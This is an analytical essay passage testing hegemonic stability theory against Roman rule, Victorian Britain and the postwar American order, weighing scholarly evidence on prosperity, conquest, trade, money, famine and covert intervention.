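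Wilson distrusts all such calculations. Historians still disagree about whether the empire had 55 million people or 100 million, and he thinks estimates of income per person only reflect the assumptions behind them. Scheidel and Friesen themselves call their method "controlled conjecture". Scheidel (2022) replies to such doubts in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, arguing that comparison with other economies constrains the guesses. Scheidel and Friesen's gloomy picture of the majority also fits poorly with wage records from Roman Egypt, where family incomes rose from about twice subsistence at the start of the first century to about four times subsistence just before the plague.

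*Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), the source of those Egyptian wages, also has the largest collection of Roman skeletons, covering more than 10,000 adults who lived between 500 BC and AD 750. Few skeletons are complete, so the study combined the lengths of several arm and leg bones into a single score for how well people had grown. The score was lowest in the late first century AD, near the height of Roman power. It recovered slowly from the second century and then quickly from the fifth, as the western empire collapsed. Yet while the score was falling, people ate more meat and fruit and lived in better houses.

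Jongman and colleagues think infectious disease explains this. Roman cities were crowded and dirty, many houses had the toilet in the kitchen, and the roads and shipping that carried goods also carried germs. They concede that burial customs may distort the result. Many Romans of the early empire, perhaps especially the better-off, cremated their dead, so the surviving skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor.

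*Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on England* (Pitt 2025) points the same way, at least for towns. It examined the remains of 372 children who died before the age of three and a half and 274 women of childbearing age. Signs of disease or malnutrition appeared in 26% of the Iron Age children, 41% of those from the Roman countryside and 61.5% of those from Roman towns. Among the women, the rate in the Roman countryside was almost the same as before the conquest (about 63%), but in the towns it was 81%. Few Iron Age burials survive, and children who died young are a poor sample of all children. Still, the difference between town and country is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that the harm came more from the towns than from Roman government as such, although Rome built the towns.

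### The price of conquest

Roman armies killed and enslaved people on a huge scale. In 167 BC they sacked 70 towns in Epirus, in northwestern Greece, and sold 150,000 people into slavery, according to ancient historians. Plutarch wrote that Julius Caesar killed a million people in Gaul in the 50s BC and captured another million. Ancient writers often inflated such figures. Modern historians commonly estimate that around a tenth of the empire's population was enslaved. Slaves and convicts worked many of the mines whose fumes reached Greenland.

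The revolts show that Roman rule could harm even people who had cooperated with it. Prasutagus, king of the Iceni in eastern Britain, was a Roman ally who left half his kingdom to the emperor, hoping to protect the rest for his daughters. When he died, around AD 60, Roman officials seized everything, flogged his widow Boudica and raped the daughters. Boudica's army then burned Colchester, London and St Albans. The historian Tacitus reports that 70,000 Romans and allies died, and perhaps 80,000 Britons in the final battle.

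The Jews revolted three times, in AD 66, 115 and 132. Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70, and after the last revolt it barred Jews from the city and renamed the province. The later historian Cassius Dio claimed that 580,000 people died in the fighting of the 130s, and even a fraction of that number would have devastated a small province.

Tacitus also wrote the most famous attack on the Roman peace. In his biography of his father-in-law, the general Agricola, a Caledonian chief named Calgacus tells his men before a battle in about AD 83 that the Romans "make a desert and call it peace". Tacitus almost certainly invented the speech, so it is poor evidence of what Caledonians thought, but it shows that a Roman senator understood the case against his own empire and felt free to publish it.

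Tacitus also wrote a speech making the opposite case. In his *Histories*, the general Cerialis tells rebellious Gauls that peace requires armies, armies require pay and pay requires taxes, and that if the Romans left, every people would be at war with every other. This is close to the coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory. Both speeches can be true, because Calgacus was talking to people Rome was about to conquer, while Cerialis was talking to people whose great-grandparents it had conquered. Even so, Rome does badly on abuse of the weak, and the later peace does not make up for the earlier killing.

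### Wars over the throne

Rome defeated its great Mediterranean rivals one at a time, and by the first century BC none was left. After that, the most destructive wars within its territory were often between Romans. Civil wars ended the Republic and brought Augustus to power, and under the emperors Romans still fought each other for control of a state that no other state could match.

When Nero killed himself in 68, nobody had an agreed right to succeed him. Over the next year and a half, soldiers in Spain, in Rome, on the Rhine and in the East each backed a candidate. Galba, Otho and Vitellius ruled and died in turn before Vespasian won. During the war, Vespasian's troops sacked the Italian city of Cremona for four days. In 193 the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to a rich senator. Three frontier commanders then fought over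 it until 197.

The worst period was from 235 to 284, when more than 20 emperors ruled in 50 years and nearly all of them died violently. Archaeologists found seven men in a third-century mass grave at Mursa, in modern Croatia, where an emperor defeated a usurper in about 260. The men were probably soldiers, according to *Multidisciplinary study of human remains from the 3rd century mass grave*. Gaul and Syria broke away for years under their own rulers. Goths and Persians raided across frontiers whose garrisons had left to fight other Romans. The silver content of the main coin fell below 4%, and McConnell and colleagues found the lowest lead emissions since 900 BC, though a second great plague was also partly to blame.

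These wars had similar causes. The legions that guarded the frontiers were also the strongest force inside them, so whoever won over most of the legions had no rival left to fear. The throne could not be shared, and a defeated claimant usually died. An emperor could promise to spare a popular general, but the general knew the emperor would later have good reason to break that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it made rebellion the safer choice even for a general who had never wanted the throne. Soldiers came to expect a large payment from each new emperor, so they profited from frequent changes.

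The long calm of the second century was partly due to luck. Four emperors in a row had no surviving son, and each adopted a capable adult as his heir. Marcus Aurelius had a son, Commodus, whose murder at the end of 192 led to the next civil war. Rome's record on avoiding breakdown is mixed. The empire recovered from the crisis of the third century and survived in the west until 476, an unusually long time for any political order, but it never found a reliable way to transfer power peacefully.

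### Was it better that Rome never came back?

After the western empire fell, towns shrank, trade declined, and people became poorer by most material measures. The historian Walter Scheidel nevertheless calls the fall of Rome "the great escape", as Stanford News (2019) reports. Scheidel writes in *Escape from Rome* that Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people and that no later power ruled more than about 20%. China, by contrast, rebuilt its empire repeatedly. He examines seven occasions when someone might have restored an empire of Roman size in Europe, from the eastern emperors' campaigns in the sixth century to Napoleon, and concludes that none came close.

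In Scheidel's view this failure was the most important precondition for modern economic growth. A Cato Institute review quotes his summary that Rome made modern development possible by "going away and never coming back". Competing states had to innovate or lose ground, and no single ruler could suppress a new idea everywhere. Scheidel argues that the other proposed causes of the Industrial Revolution, including trade, colonies, scientific culture and constant war, all depended on Europe being divided.

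This is a serious argument, but it rests on a comparison between a handful of regions, and Europe differed from China in many other ways. Division cannot have been enough, since Europe stayed divided for more than a thousand years before growth took off. Scheidel admits that Rome may have helped by leaving behind a common religion and learned language. The same competition also produced centuries of European wars and then the conquest of much of the world. Still, the argument identifies a harm that the four tests miss, since a dominant power can hold back improvements that people living under it would never know to ask for.

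### An empire, not a hegemony

The Roman peace is weak evidence for hegemonic stability theory because most of it was peace within a state. Gauls stopped fighting each other after they lost the power to make war. This supports the older idea that governments reduce violence among the people they govern, but it is little evidence that a strong state can keep the peace among states that remain independent.

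Rome first tried something like hegemony, but it did not last, and no outside power was strong enough to make Rome keep its promises. In 196 BC the general Flamininus announced at the Isthmian Games that the Greek cities would be free, with no garrisons and no tribute. Rome withdrew its troops two years later but went on settling the Greeks' quarrels and expecting obedience. In 146 BC, after a war with a league of Greek cities, it destroyed Corinth and sold the survivors into slavery. Many of Rome's client kingdoms lost their independence more quietly, often when a king died, as happened in Judaea, Thrace and Mauretania.

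Yet the empire admitted the people it conquered to citizenship and high office, which a hegemon rarely does. Provincials entered the Senate. Trajan, born in Spain, and Septimius Severus, born in what is now Libya, became emperors. In 212 Severus's son Caracalla made nearly every free person in the empire a citizen. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought Caracalla did it to make more people pay inheritance tax.

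## Did British supremacy create free trade and open seas?

Nineteenth-century Britain is a better test of hegemonic stability theory than Rome, because its main rivals stayed independent. When the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, no other country had a comparable navy, and British factories were decades ahead of those on the continent. By 1880 Britain led the world in trade and foreign investment, with France a distant second in Krasner's figures. London was the center of world banking. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) cites an estimate that merchants settled 60% of world trade in British pounds.

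This power had limits. The American economy was already more than a third larger than Britain's in 1860, and Britain could do little by itself on the European continent. Lacher and Germann's *Before Hegemony* notes that Britain spent a smaller share of its income on its armed forces from 1820 to 1913 than any other great power. Its income was large enough that this share still bought the world's biggest navy, and an island may need little else, but a navy could not stop an army on land. When Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark in 1864, Britain did not intervene, although it had guaranteed Denmark's security. *Before Hegemony* concludes that Britain was never a hegemon at all, which would leave the United States after 1945 as the only plausible case. Its conclusion about Britain seems right for the continent but too strong for the sea.

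### Free trade in Europe

Britain began cutting its tariffs in the 1820s, and in 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain. Most other European states also cut tariffs before the late 1870s, and trade grew faster than national incomes. Krasner counts the period from 1820 to 1879 as a success for the theory because trade became more open as Britain rose. But the United States and Russia kept high tariffs.

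Krasner also counts the next two decades as a success for the theory, because European countries raised their tariffs while Britain's lead shrank. But Austria-Hungary raised tariffs in 1876 and Germany in 1879, just as Britain was reaching its peak by Krasner's own measures. The immediate cause was cheap grain from the American Midwest, which new railways had brought within reach of European markets. The theory fits the period after 1900 less well, because Britain's lead shrank further, yet trade grew relative to income and became less concentrated in regional blocs. Krasner attributes this to a burst of lending by Britain, France and Germany, which gave foreigners the money to buy European goods.

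A hegemon that wanted open markets should have worked to open them. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, found that Britain generally did not. In a standard history of British commercial policy, McKeown found only one clear case of Britain using another issue as leverage over tariffs. In 1836, Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised them anyway.

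McKeown thinks tariffs followed the business cycle instead. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a chapter by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, summarizes the idea as trade opening when the world is prosperous and closing in depressions. This fits the tariffs of the late 1870s, which came a few years into a long slump. Unlike Krasner's theory, it also fits the boom after 1900. But open trade may itself have caused some of the prosperity, so the business cycle is not a complete explanation either.

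The best-known step toward free trade in Europe was the Cobden-Chevalier treaty, which Britain and France signed in 1860. It included a most-favored-nation clause, in which each country promised the other any lower tariff it later granted to anyone else. Britain and France then signed similar treaties with other countries, so a tariff cut for one treaty partner automatically extended to the others. If France lowered its duty on Belgian iron, the lower duty applied to British iron too.

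Lacher and Germann credit this network mainly to France. British governments preferred each country to cut its own tariffs without bargaining, as Britain had done. Britain also had little left to offer because it had already opened its market, while France still had high tariffs to trade away. But British power did play a part because, according to Krasner, Napoleon III cared more about good relations with Britain than about the economics of the treaty.

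Economic historians disagree about how much the treaties achieved. *Does bilateralism promote trade* (Flandreau and Accominotti, 2005) found that they did not increase trade, and that they came at the end of a period in which countries had been cutting tariffs independently. *Effects of Bilateralism and the MFN Clause on International Trade* (Lampe, 2009) looked at separate goods and found that exports of a good rose when a treaty cut the duty on it, but that total trade did not rise. *Revisiting the 'Cobden-Chevalier network' trade and welfare effects* (Timini, 2023) found large gains for the members, using a method that also counts what countries sold at home. Counting domestic sales matters because a country that cuts tariffs for many partners at once will buy more from all of them and less from its own producers, and comparing only foreign partners with each other can miss that shift.

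Timini's result is probably the most reliable, but it does not support hegemonic stability theory much. Members of the treaty network supplied its benefits to one another, and countries without treaties often paid higher duties. Britain's own market was closer to a public good, because it stayed open until the First World War even to countries such as Germany and the United States that taxed British exports. Kindleberger wanted a stabilizer to keep its market open in this way.

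### Free trade by force

Outside Europe, Britain often opened markets by force. After losing a war to Britain in 1842, China had to keep its tariffs at about 5%. In India, which Britain ruled, officials abolished the duties on imported cotton cloth in 1882 under pressure from Lancashire's mills. When they brought the duties back in the 1890s to raise money, they put a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills so that the duties wouldn't put Lancashire at a disadvantage.

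*Trade and Empire* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2008) found that belonging to an empire roughly doubled trade, based on more than 21,000 observations of trade between pairs of countries from 1870 to 1913. Shared languages, shared currencies and preferential tariffs within empires explain part of the increase. The effect was similar in the French, German, Spanish and American empires, which suggests that it came from imperial rule in general rather than from Britain's belief in free trade.

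So Britain opened trade most reliably where it governed or could dictate terms, which is mostly empire rather than hegemony by the definitions used here. We also cannot infer from the doubling of trade whether the colonies gained from it, since they did not choose what to tax or whom to trade with.

### The gold standard

Under the gold standard, each government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, which kept exchange rates nearly constant. Britain had been on a gold standard in practice since 1717, when Isaac Newton, as Master of the Mint, overvalued gold coins and so drove silver ones out of circulation. It adopted the standard officially in 1821. Almost no other country did the same over the next fifty years, when British industry was furthest ahead.

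According to Eichengreen, the other countries moved to gold mainly because silver was losing value. Miners found huge deposits in Nevada, and the London price of silver fell by 15% between 1871 and 1881. Countries that used silver as money faced inflation if they kept coining it. Germany switched to gold in 1871, and most others followed. Britain's example made gold more attractive, especially to governments that wanted to borrow in London, but Eichengreen thinks these countries had enough reason to switch without it.

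Once the gold standard was running, the Bank of England had unusual influence over it. When the Bank raised its interest rate, money flowed to London from abroad, and other central banks usually raised their own rates to keep their gold. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the Bank could almost have claimed to be "the conductor of the international orchestra". Eichengreen agrees that London gave the others a signal to follow, but he thinks this worked because central banks already shared the main goal of protecting their gold reserves.

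Poorer countries bore most of the costs. When London and then Paris and Berlin raised interest rates, they drew money out of Latin America and other regions whose small financial markets could not compete. Currency crises under the gold standard therefore happened mainly outside Europe and North America. Eichengreen concludes that if any hegemon ran the system, it was Europe's financial centers together.

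He also built a model of why a dominant country may be bad at enforcing monetary rules. Suppose a country can gain 12 in extra sales by devaluing its currency, at the expense of its only trading partner. Each devaluation also does 20 in damage to trade, which the two countries bear in proportion to their size. If they are equally large, a country that devalues bears 10 of the damage and comes out 2 ahead. But its partner then has the same reason to devalue, which would leave each of them 20 worse off than at the start, and because both can foresee this, neither devalues in the first place.

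Now suppose one country has 20% of the combined economy. It bears only 4 of the damage, so devaluing brings it a net gain of 8. The large country loses 28, but retaliating would win back only 12 and cost it another 16, so it does nothing. It would do better to pay the small country between 8 and 28 not to devalue. In this model a hegemon reliably follows the rules itself but is poor at enforcing them, and small countries have some power to extract payments from it. This is the same "exploitation" of the great by the small that Olson described, but it works through currencies rather than armies.

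Kindleberger's stabilizer was also supposed to lend in a crisis, and Britain fits this part of the theory badly. Eichengreen notes that in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England would have been a "borrower of last resort" rather than a lender. Cooper lists a gold loan from the Bank of France to the Bank of England in 1890, when the London bank Barings nearly failed, and French purchases of English bills in 1906, 1907, 1909 and 1910.

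Other historians doubt that this amounted to much cooperation. Flandreau (1997), in *Central Bank Co-operation in Historical Perspective*, argues that it was never reciprocal or institutionalized. Bordo and Schenk call cooperation "quite limited" and point out that France lent on commercial terms. They think the Bank of England could hold very little gold because it had long kept its promises. If they are right, the Bank's reputation did more for the system than French help did. Either way, Britain was not rescuing the others, and its main contribution was a currency that everyone trusted, which it could provide with little sacrifice.

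### Pirates and slave traders

The theory fits the evidence best at sea. The Royal Navy fought pirates from the Mediterranean to the South China Sea, and from the 1820s the Admiralty sold its charts to ships of any nation. In 1849 Parliament repealed most of the Navigation Acts, which had reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships. Britain had the motive Olson describes, because it owned the largest merchant fleet and so stood to gain enough from safe, open seas to provide them even if other countries contributed nothing.

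It had no such reason to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the people whom slavers took across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar with slave labor. Parliament nevertheless banned the British slave trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else's. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly from disease, and about 1.8% of national income every year. (The items in their table actually add up to 1.95%.)

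Most of that money was lost business. Patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05% of national income a year, less than a quarter of what rich countries gave in untied development aid in the late twentieth century. The largest items were the lost profits of the slave trade itself, at 0.55%, and lost exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54%. Another 0.09% compensated slave owners for freeing their slaves in the 1830s, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. We would not normally call someone generous for giving up income from stealing. Still, very few governments have voluntarily given up such a profitable business, and foreign competitors gained from Britain's decision. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850.

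The campaign was slow because international law protected foreign merchant ships in peacetime, so a slaver could escape by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to British searches. Britain had to negotiate treaties one country at a time. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the result as one of the first international treaty regimes, backed by military force. Slavers carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Historians usually credit the British patrols with freeing around 150,000 in all.

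Force worked better against weak states. Britain began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, and in 1850 its navy attacked slave ships inside Brazilian ports. Brazil then enforced its own ban, and Cuba, the last large importer, followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80% of the reduction in the slave trade to direct British efforts. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns that people have mythologized the campaign, and concludes that liberal states should use force sparingly.

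The campaign also damaged Britain's relations with stronger countries. France and the United States suspected that the searches were an excuse to control the seas. French anger forced Britain to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel pushed Britain toward Russia, which made the tsar overconfident about British support and so helped cause the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856.

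Kaufmann and Pape point to domestic politics and religion to explain why Britain paid to fight slavery. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who saw slavery, the aristocracy and a corrupt established church as parts of one national sin for which God would punish England. They were never close to a majority, and their three largest churches had about 6% of English adults in the mid-1830s. But the main parties were closely matched, and at several points one of them needed the Dissenters' votes. The Dissenters gave decisive support to the Whigs in 1832, and the following year Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

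Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on whether to end Britain's anti-slavery patrols, which found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than anything else. This is encouraging because it means a dominant power can act against its material interests. But the policy depended on a particular religious movement holding the balance of power in Parliament, and the people who benefited most had no influence over whether it would.

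### Opium, conquest and famine

While the Royal Navy was hunting slavers off Africa, it also fought a war in China that served opium smugglers. The East India Company controlled opium production in Bengal, and private merchants smuggled the drug into China, where it was illegal. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it, and Britain sent a fleet. By the treaty of 1842 China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars. By a common estimate, the war killed or wounded about 20,000 Chinese, while fewer than 100 British soldiers and sailors died in battle. Britain and France fought China again from 1856 to 1860, burned the emperor's Summer Palace and got China to legalize the opium trade.

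The policy also had moral opponents in Britain. In 1840 the young William Gladstone, later prime minister, called the war unjust and disgraceful, and the government survived a motion against its China policy by only nine votes. A few different votes could have changed a great deal, as they could have in the campaign against the slave trade.

Conquest continued throughout the century. Britain took the Punjab in 1849, suppressed a large Indian rebellion in 1857 and 1858, and seized much of Africa after 1880. Better weapons made some of these wars one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns killed around 10,000 men in a morning and lost about 50. During the South African War of 1899 to 1902, the British army put Boer families and Black Africans in camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died.

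Famine killed far more people than war did. India's famine of 1876 to 1878 killed an estimated 5 million to 10 million people, out of a population of roughly 250 million. Two more famines struck between 1896 and 1902. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), the historian Mike Davis gives a range of 12 to 29 million deaths for the three together. The range is wide because officials recorded deaths poorly and nobody can cleanly separate deaths from famine from deaths in the epidemics that came with it.

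Davis blames British policy as much as drought. The government kept collecting taxes, merchants exported grain while people starved, and officials believed that free markets would feed the country. He argues that earlier Indian rulers had often done more to protect peasants in bad years.

The economic historian Tirthankar Roy disagrees, putting more weight on India's unreliable monsoon and on a government that knew too little and had too few resources to respond well. Famine also struck outside British rule. The same drought killed perhaps 9 to 13 million people in northern China, which had its own emperor, though Davis argues that foreign wars had weakened him. Some British projects also helped. In a 2010 study of colonial India, Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that failed rains caused much less famine once a district had a railway.

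The best evidence that Britain could have saved more people is that it had recently done so. When the rains failed in Bihar in 1873, the official Richard Temple imported several hundred thousand tons of rice from Burma, and very few people died. Critics in Britain and India attacked him for the expense. Four years later, in southern India, Temple cut the ration on relief works to about a pound of grain a day for men doing heavy labor, and the death rate in some camps was appalling. The weather does not explain that change. The government ordered spending cuts in 1877 but paid for an invasion of Afghanistan the next year.

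Something similar had happened in Ireland. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about 3 million people a day. The British government closed them that autumn, and about a million people died over the whole famine. Ireland even had members in Parliament, but too few to decide policy, and most of the starving could not vote.

Olson's arithmetic would predict these cases. Many of the deaths were avoidable, even though Britain did not cause the droughts or the potato blight. Britain's record on abuse of the weak is very bad, and ending the slave trade does not make up for it.

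### Who kept the peace in Europe?

Europe had no general war between 1815 and 1914. The historian Paul Schroeder estimated that Europe's battle deaths, relative to its population, were about seven times as high in the eighteenth century as in the nineteenth. Admirers of the "Pax Britannica", or British peace, give Britain much of the credit.

The Concert of Europe better explains the first half of the period. It was an agreement among Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, which France joined in 1818, to settle major disputes by consultation. The powers expected one another not to take territory without the others' consent. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, for example, they held a conference in London, recognized the new country and made it neutral, though France could easily have annexed part of it. Lacher and Germann cite scholars who find that Britain had no special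 rank in the Concert, and that the system had no single author or guarantor.

The dates also suggest that the Concert, rather than British power, kept the peace. From 1815 to 1853, the great powers mostly followed the Concert's rules and did not fight one another. From 1853 to 1871, they broke the rules repeatedly and fought four wars among themselves. One was the Crimean War, in which Britain fought and at least half a million people died. Britain's economic lead was still growing in this second period, so Europe should have become safer if British supremacy had been keeping the peace.

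The Concert may deserve less credit than this suggests, since the powers were also exhausted after Napoleon and afraid that another war would bring revolution. That fear made the Concert harsh. Austrian troops crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, and a French army did the same in Spain in 1823. Britain objected to this use of the Concert but could not prevent it. It contributed to peace mainly by keeping European rivalries from spreading overseas, where its navy could stop an expedition. Outside Europe, Britain was among the most frequent attackers, so the era does well on the test of peace only if we count Europe alone.

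### How the order ended

British supremacy at sea lasted about a century, much less time than Roman rule. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* summarizes the work of the political scientist George Modelski, who dates its decline from the depression of the 1870s. Coal and cotton stopped being the world's growth industries, and railways made shipping less important. Britain let the United States take first place without a war, but Germany was closer and more threatening. In 1898 Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain, and Britain responded by building more ships than Germany did.

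Britain kept its naval lead but could not prevent the First World War, which killed about 9 million soldiers. In late July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that the powers hold a conference in London, as they had during the Balkan crisis of 1912 and 1913, but Germany refused.

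## Did American leadership after 1945 restrain American power?

After 1945 the United States led through treaties and permanent organizations that set out what each member owed the others. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, argues that these organizations limited American power as well as spreading it, and that other countries accepted American leadership because of those limits. The earlier Concert of Europe had no staff, no budget and few written rules, and Britain had never tried to provide them. When Grey proposed a conference in 1914, no treaty obliged Germany to attend.

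### Why a victor might tie its own hands

A state that wins a great war suddenly becomes more powerful. Ikenberry thinks it can dominate other states, withdraw from their disputes, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that they willingly support. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and as long as they do, they have reason to arm themselves or look for other protectors.

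The victor also knows that its lead will shrink as other countries recover. It can therefore offer to limit its power now if they accept rules that will still favor it when it is weaker. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

Suppose a victor could extract 100 a year from other states by bullying them for ten years, but only 20 a year after that, once they had recovered. Over thirty years it would collect 1,400. If it instead set up rules that lasted and were worth 60 a year to it, it would collect 1,800. A leader who cared only about the first ten years would still prefer bullying, which would bring in 1,000 rather than 600. A state that expected to stay dominant for all thirty years would also prefer bullying, since it could collect 3,000.

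The weaker states also have to believe the promise, which is the same commitment problem that drove Roman generals to rebel. Ikenberry argues that they can believe it because institutions are "sticky", especially between democracies. Members build bases, joint commands and trade around them, so leaving becomes harder. Foreigners can follow a democracy's debates and lobby its politicians, which makes a sudden change of policy less likely. He compares this order to a constitution, which prevents the winner of one election from using that victory to ruin the losers for good.

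David Lake reaches a similar view by treating order as something states get in exchange for part of their independence. Lake (2009) argues in *Regional hierarchy* that a dominant state supplies security and enforces rules, and in return subordinate states obey some of its commands and regard them as rightful. How much the dominant state can command varies. A country might let it veto alliances but not set tariffs, while an empire can command almost anything.

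Lake finds that subordinate states spend a smaller share of their income on defense, trade more, and are more likely to get the dominant state's help in a crisis. They are also more likely to follow it into war, as nearly all of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars, though often without sending troops. These are only correlations, and a country in a safe region might spend little on defense whoever protected it. But if protection does explain the low spending, the dominant state is paying for a large benefit to its subordinates.

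### What Western Europe received

At Bretton Woods in 1944, delegates from 44 countries agreed on a system in which currencies had fixed values against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. This promise limited American policy, but the United States got its way on most other things. Keynes, negotiating for Britain, wanted rules that would put pressure on countries with large trade surpluses, and the Americans, who had the largest, refused. They also took about a third of the votes in the new International Monetary Fund. Zürn (2025), discussing Lake's later work, agrees that the postwar institutions reflected American dominance and were not a contract among equals. That seems right, but Ikenberry's theory requires only that the stronger side accept some limits.

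The early American terms were hard. In 1946 the United States lent Britain $3.75 billion on condition that it soon make the pound freely convertible into dollars. Britain did so in July 1947, but so many people sold pounds that it suspended convertibility within six weeks. The Marshall Plan, which began in 1948, was far more generous. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion over four years, mostly as grants, at a cost of roughly 1% of American national income a year. Washington asked the Europeans to plan their recovery together and let them discriminate against American exports in the meantime. A predatory state would not have offered this aid, though economic historians generally think it was too small to explain Europe's recovery by itself.

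NATO, which the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949, eased the allies' fear of abandonment by keeping American troops in Europe. The treaty alone offered less assurance, because it requires each member to help an ally under attack only with "such action as it deems necessary". Allies were also free to refuse cooperation. American troops left France after President de Gaulle withdrew the country from NATO's joint command in 1966 and told them to go. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep obedient governments in power. In *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), Keohane and Nye cite the historian Geir Lundestad's description of the American side as an "empire by invitation".

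This era did better on public goods than Britain's did. The United States performed all three of Kindleberger's jobs at one time or another, and it also defended its allies. World trade grew by 4,400% between 1950 and 2023, according to Keohane and Nye, though container ships and cheaper communications account for some of that growth. Many of the benefits went only to members of the postwar trade system. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, point out that these members chose to adopt the most-favored-nation rule when they could have bargained country by country. The Soviet bloc got little from the system, and its rules often left out the farm goods and textiles that poor countries most wanted to sell.

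### Governments the United States tried to overthrow

In *A World of Our Making*, Ikenberry concedes that as the American order spread beyond the West, it gave way to "more traditional imperial and great-power domination". For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched archives for one form of this domination, American attempts to replace foreign governments. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) reports that she found 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones between 1947 and 1989. The United States tried assassination, supported coups, armed rebels and secretly helped its preferred candidates in elections.

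Only 25 of the 64 covert attempts, or 39%, replaced the government. Operations against communist rule in Albania and Ukraine failed. The United States was most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democratic and allied with it. This is a problem for Ikenberry's argument, under which democratic allies should have had the least to fear.

The United States gained little even when it succeeded in replacing a government. Over the next ten years, the governments it installed were as likely to get into a military dispute with it as governments it had left alone. They were no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations or to trade more with it. Governments that survived an attempt became considerably more hostile. The target countries also had more civil wars and mass killings afterwards, especially where the attempt failed. Some of these countries were already unstable, so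 the operations did not necessarily cause all of this violence. O'Rourke argues that the operations were meant to produce friendlier governments and, on average, did not.

In 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency helped remove Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, who had taken land from an American fruit company. The United States was already bound by the charter of the Organization of American States, which it had signed in 1948 and which forbade any state to intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". A civil war began in Guatemala in 1960 and killed about 200,000 people over 36 years. A truth commission backed by the United Nations blamed the Guatemalan state and its allied militias for 93% of the abuses it documented.

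The United States treated West Germany much better than Guatemala. Lake (2020), in *How to Run an Empire*, argues that the United States rules indirectly, by supporting a local group that wants roughly what it wants. Lake contrasts Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, with Adolfo Díaz, who was president of Nicaragua twice between 1911 and 1929 with American support. Adenauer's policies had wide support among voters, so the United States could get what it wanted from a democracy. Where only a small elite shares American aims, that elite has to rule against everyone else, and the people it rules come to resent the United States for backing it. Lake, in *Indirect Rule*, counts anti-Americanism among the results.

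Lake's explanation implies that a government can gain from exchanging compliance for order while most of its people lose, and statistics on trade and defense spending would not show the loss. The United States treated the weak better than Rome or Victorian Britain did, since it annexed little territory after 1945 and gave up the Philippines in 1946, but it still treated them badly. The war in Vietnam alone killed more than a million people by most estimates.

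### When the leader broke its own rules

By 1971 foreigners held far more dollars than the United States could exchange for gold at $35 an ounce. Washington had already pressed its allies not to request the exchange. In 1967 the head of West Germany's central bank promised in writing that the bank would keep its dollars, during talks in which the Americans had linked their troop numbers in Germany to German financial help. On August 15, 1971, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports, without consulting the allies. He removed the surcharge in December, after Japan, West Germany and others had agreed to raise the value of their currencies. By March 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates had ended.

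The United States could not have kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold forever, but it chose to end it by ultimatum. This counts against Eichengreen's model of a dominant country that reliably keeps monetary rules. The model treats the country as a single actor, which leaves out domestic politics such as Nixon's need to win the 1972 election. The breach did little harm to the wider order. The dollar remained the world's main currency, and governments agreed on further tariff cuts in 1979. The allies had no better currency, and they still needed American troops.

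The invasion of Iraq in 2003 broke a more serious rule. The United States and Britain asked the UN Security Council to authorize the war, withdrew the request when they lacked the votes, and invaded anyway. They found none of the banned weapons they had cited to justify the war. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Institutions did not prevent the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but ignoring them was expensive for the United States. The Security Council had authorized the 1991 Gulf War, and other governments paid about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States paid almost all of its own costs, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. Roland (2003), a review of *After Victory* published that spring, suggested reminding American leaders who resented institutional restraints that these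 had made their power "as durable and acceptable as it is today".

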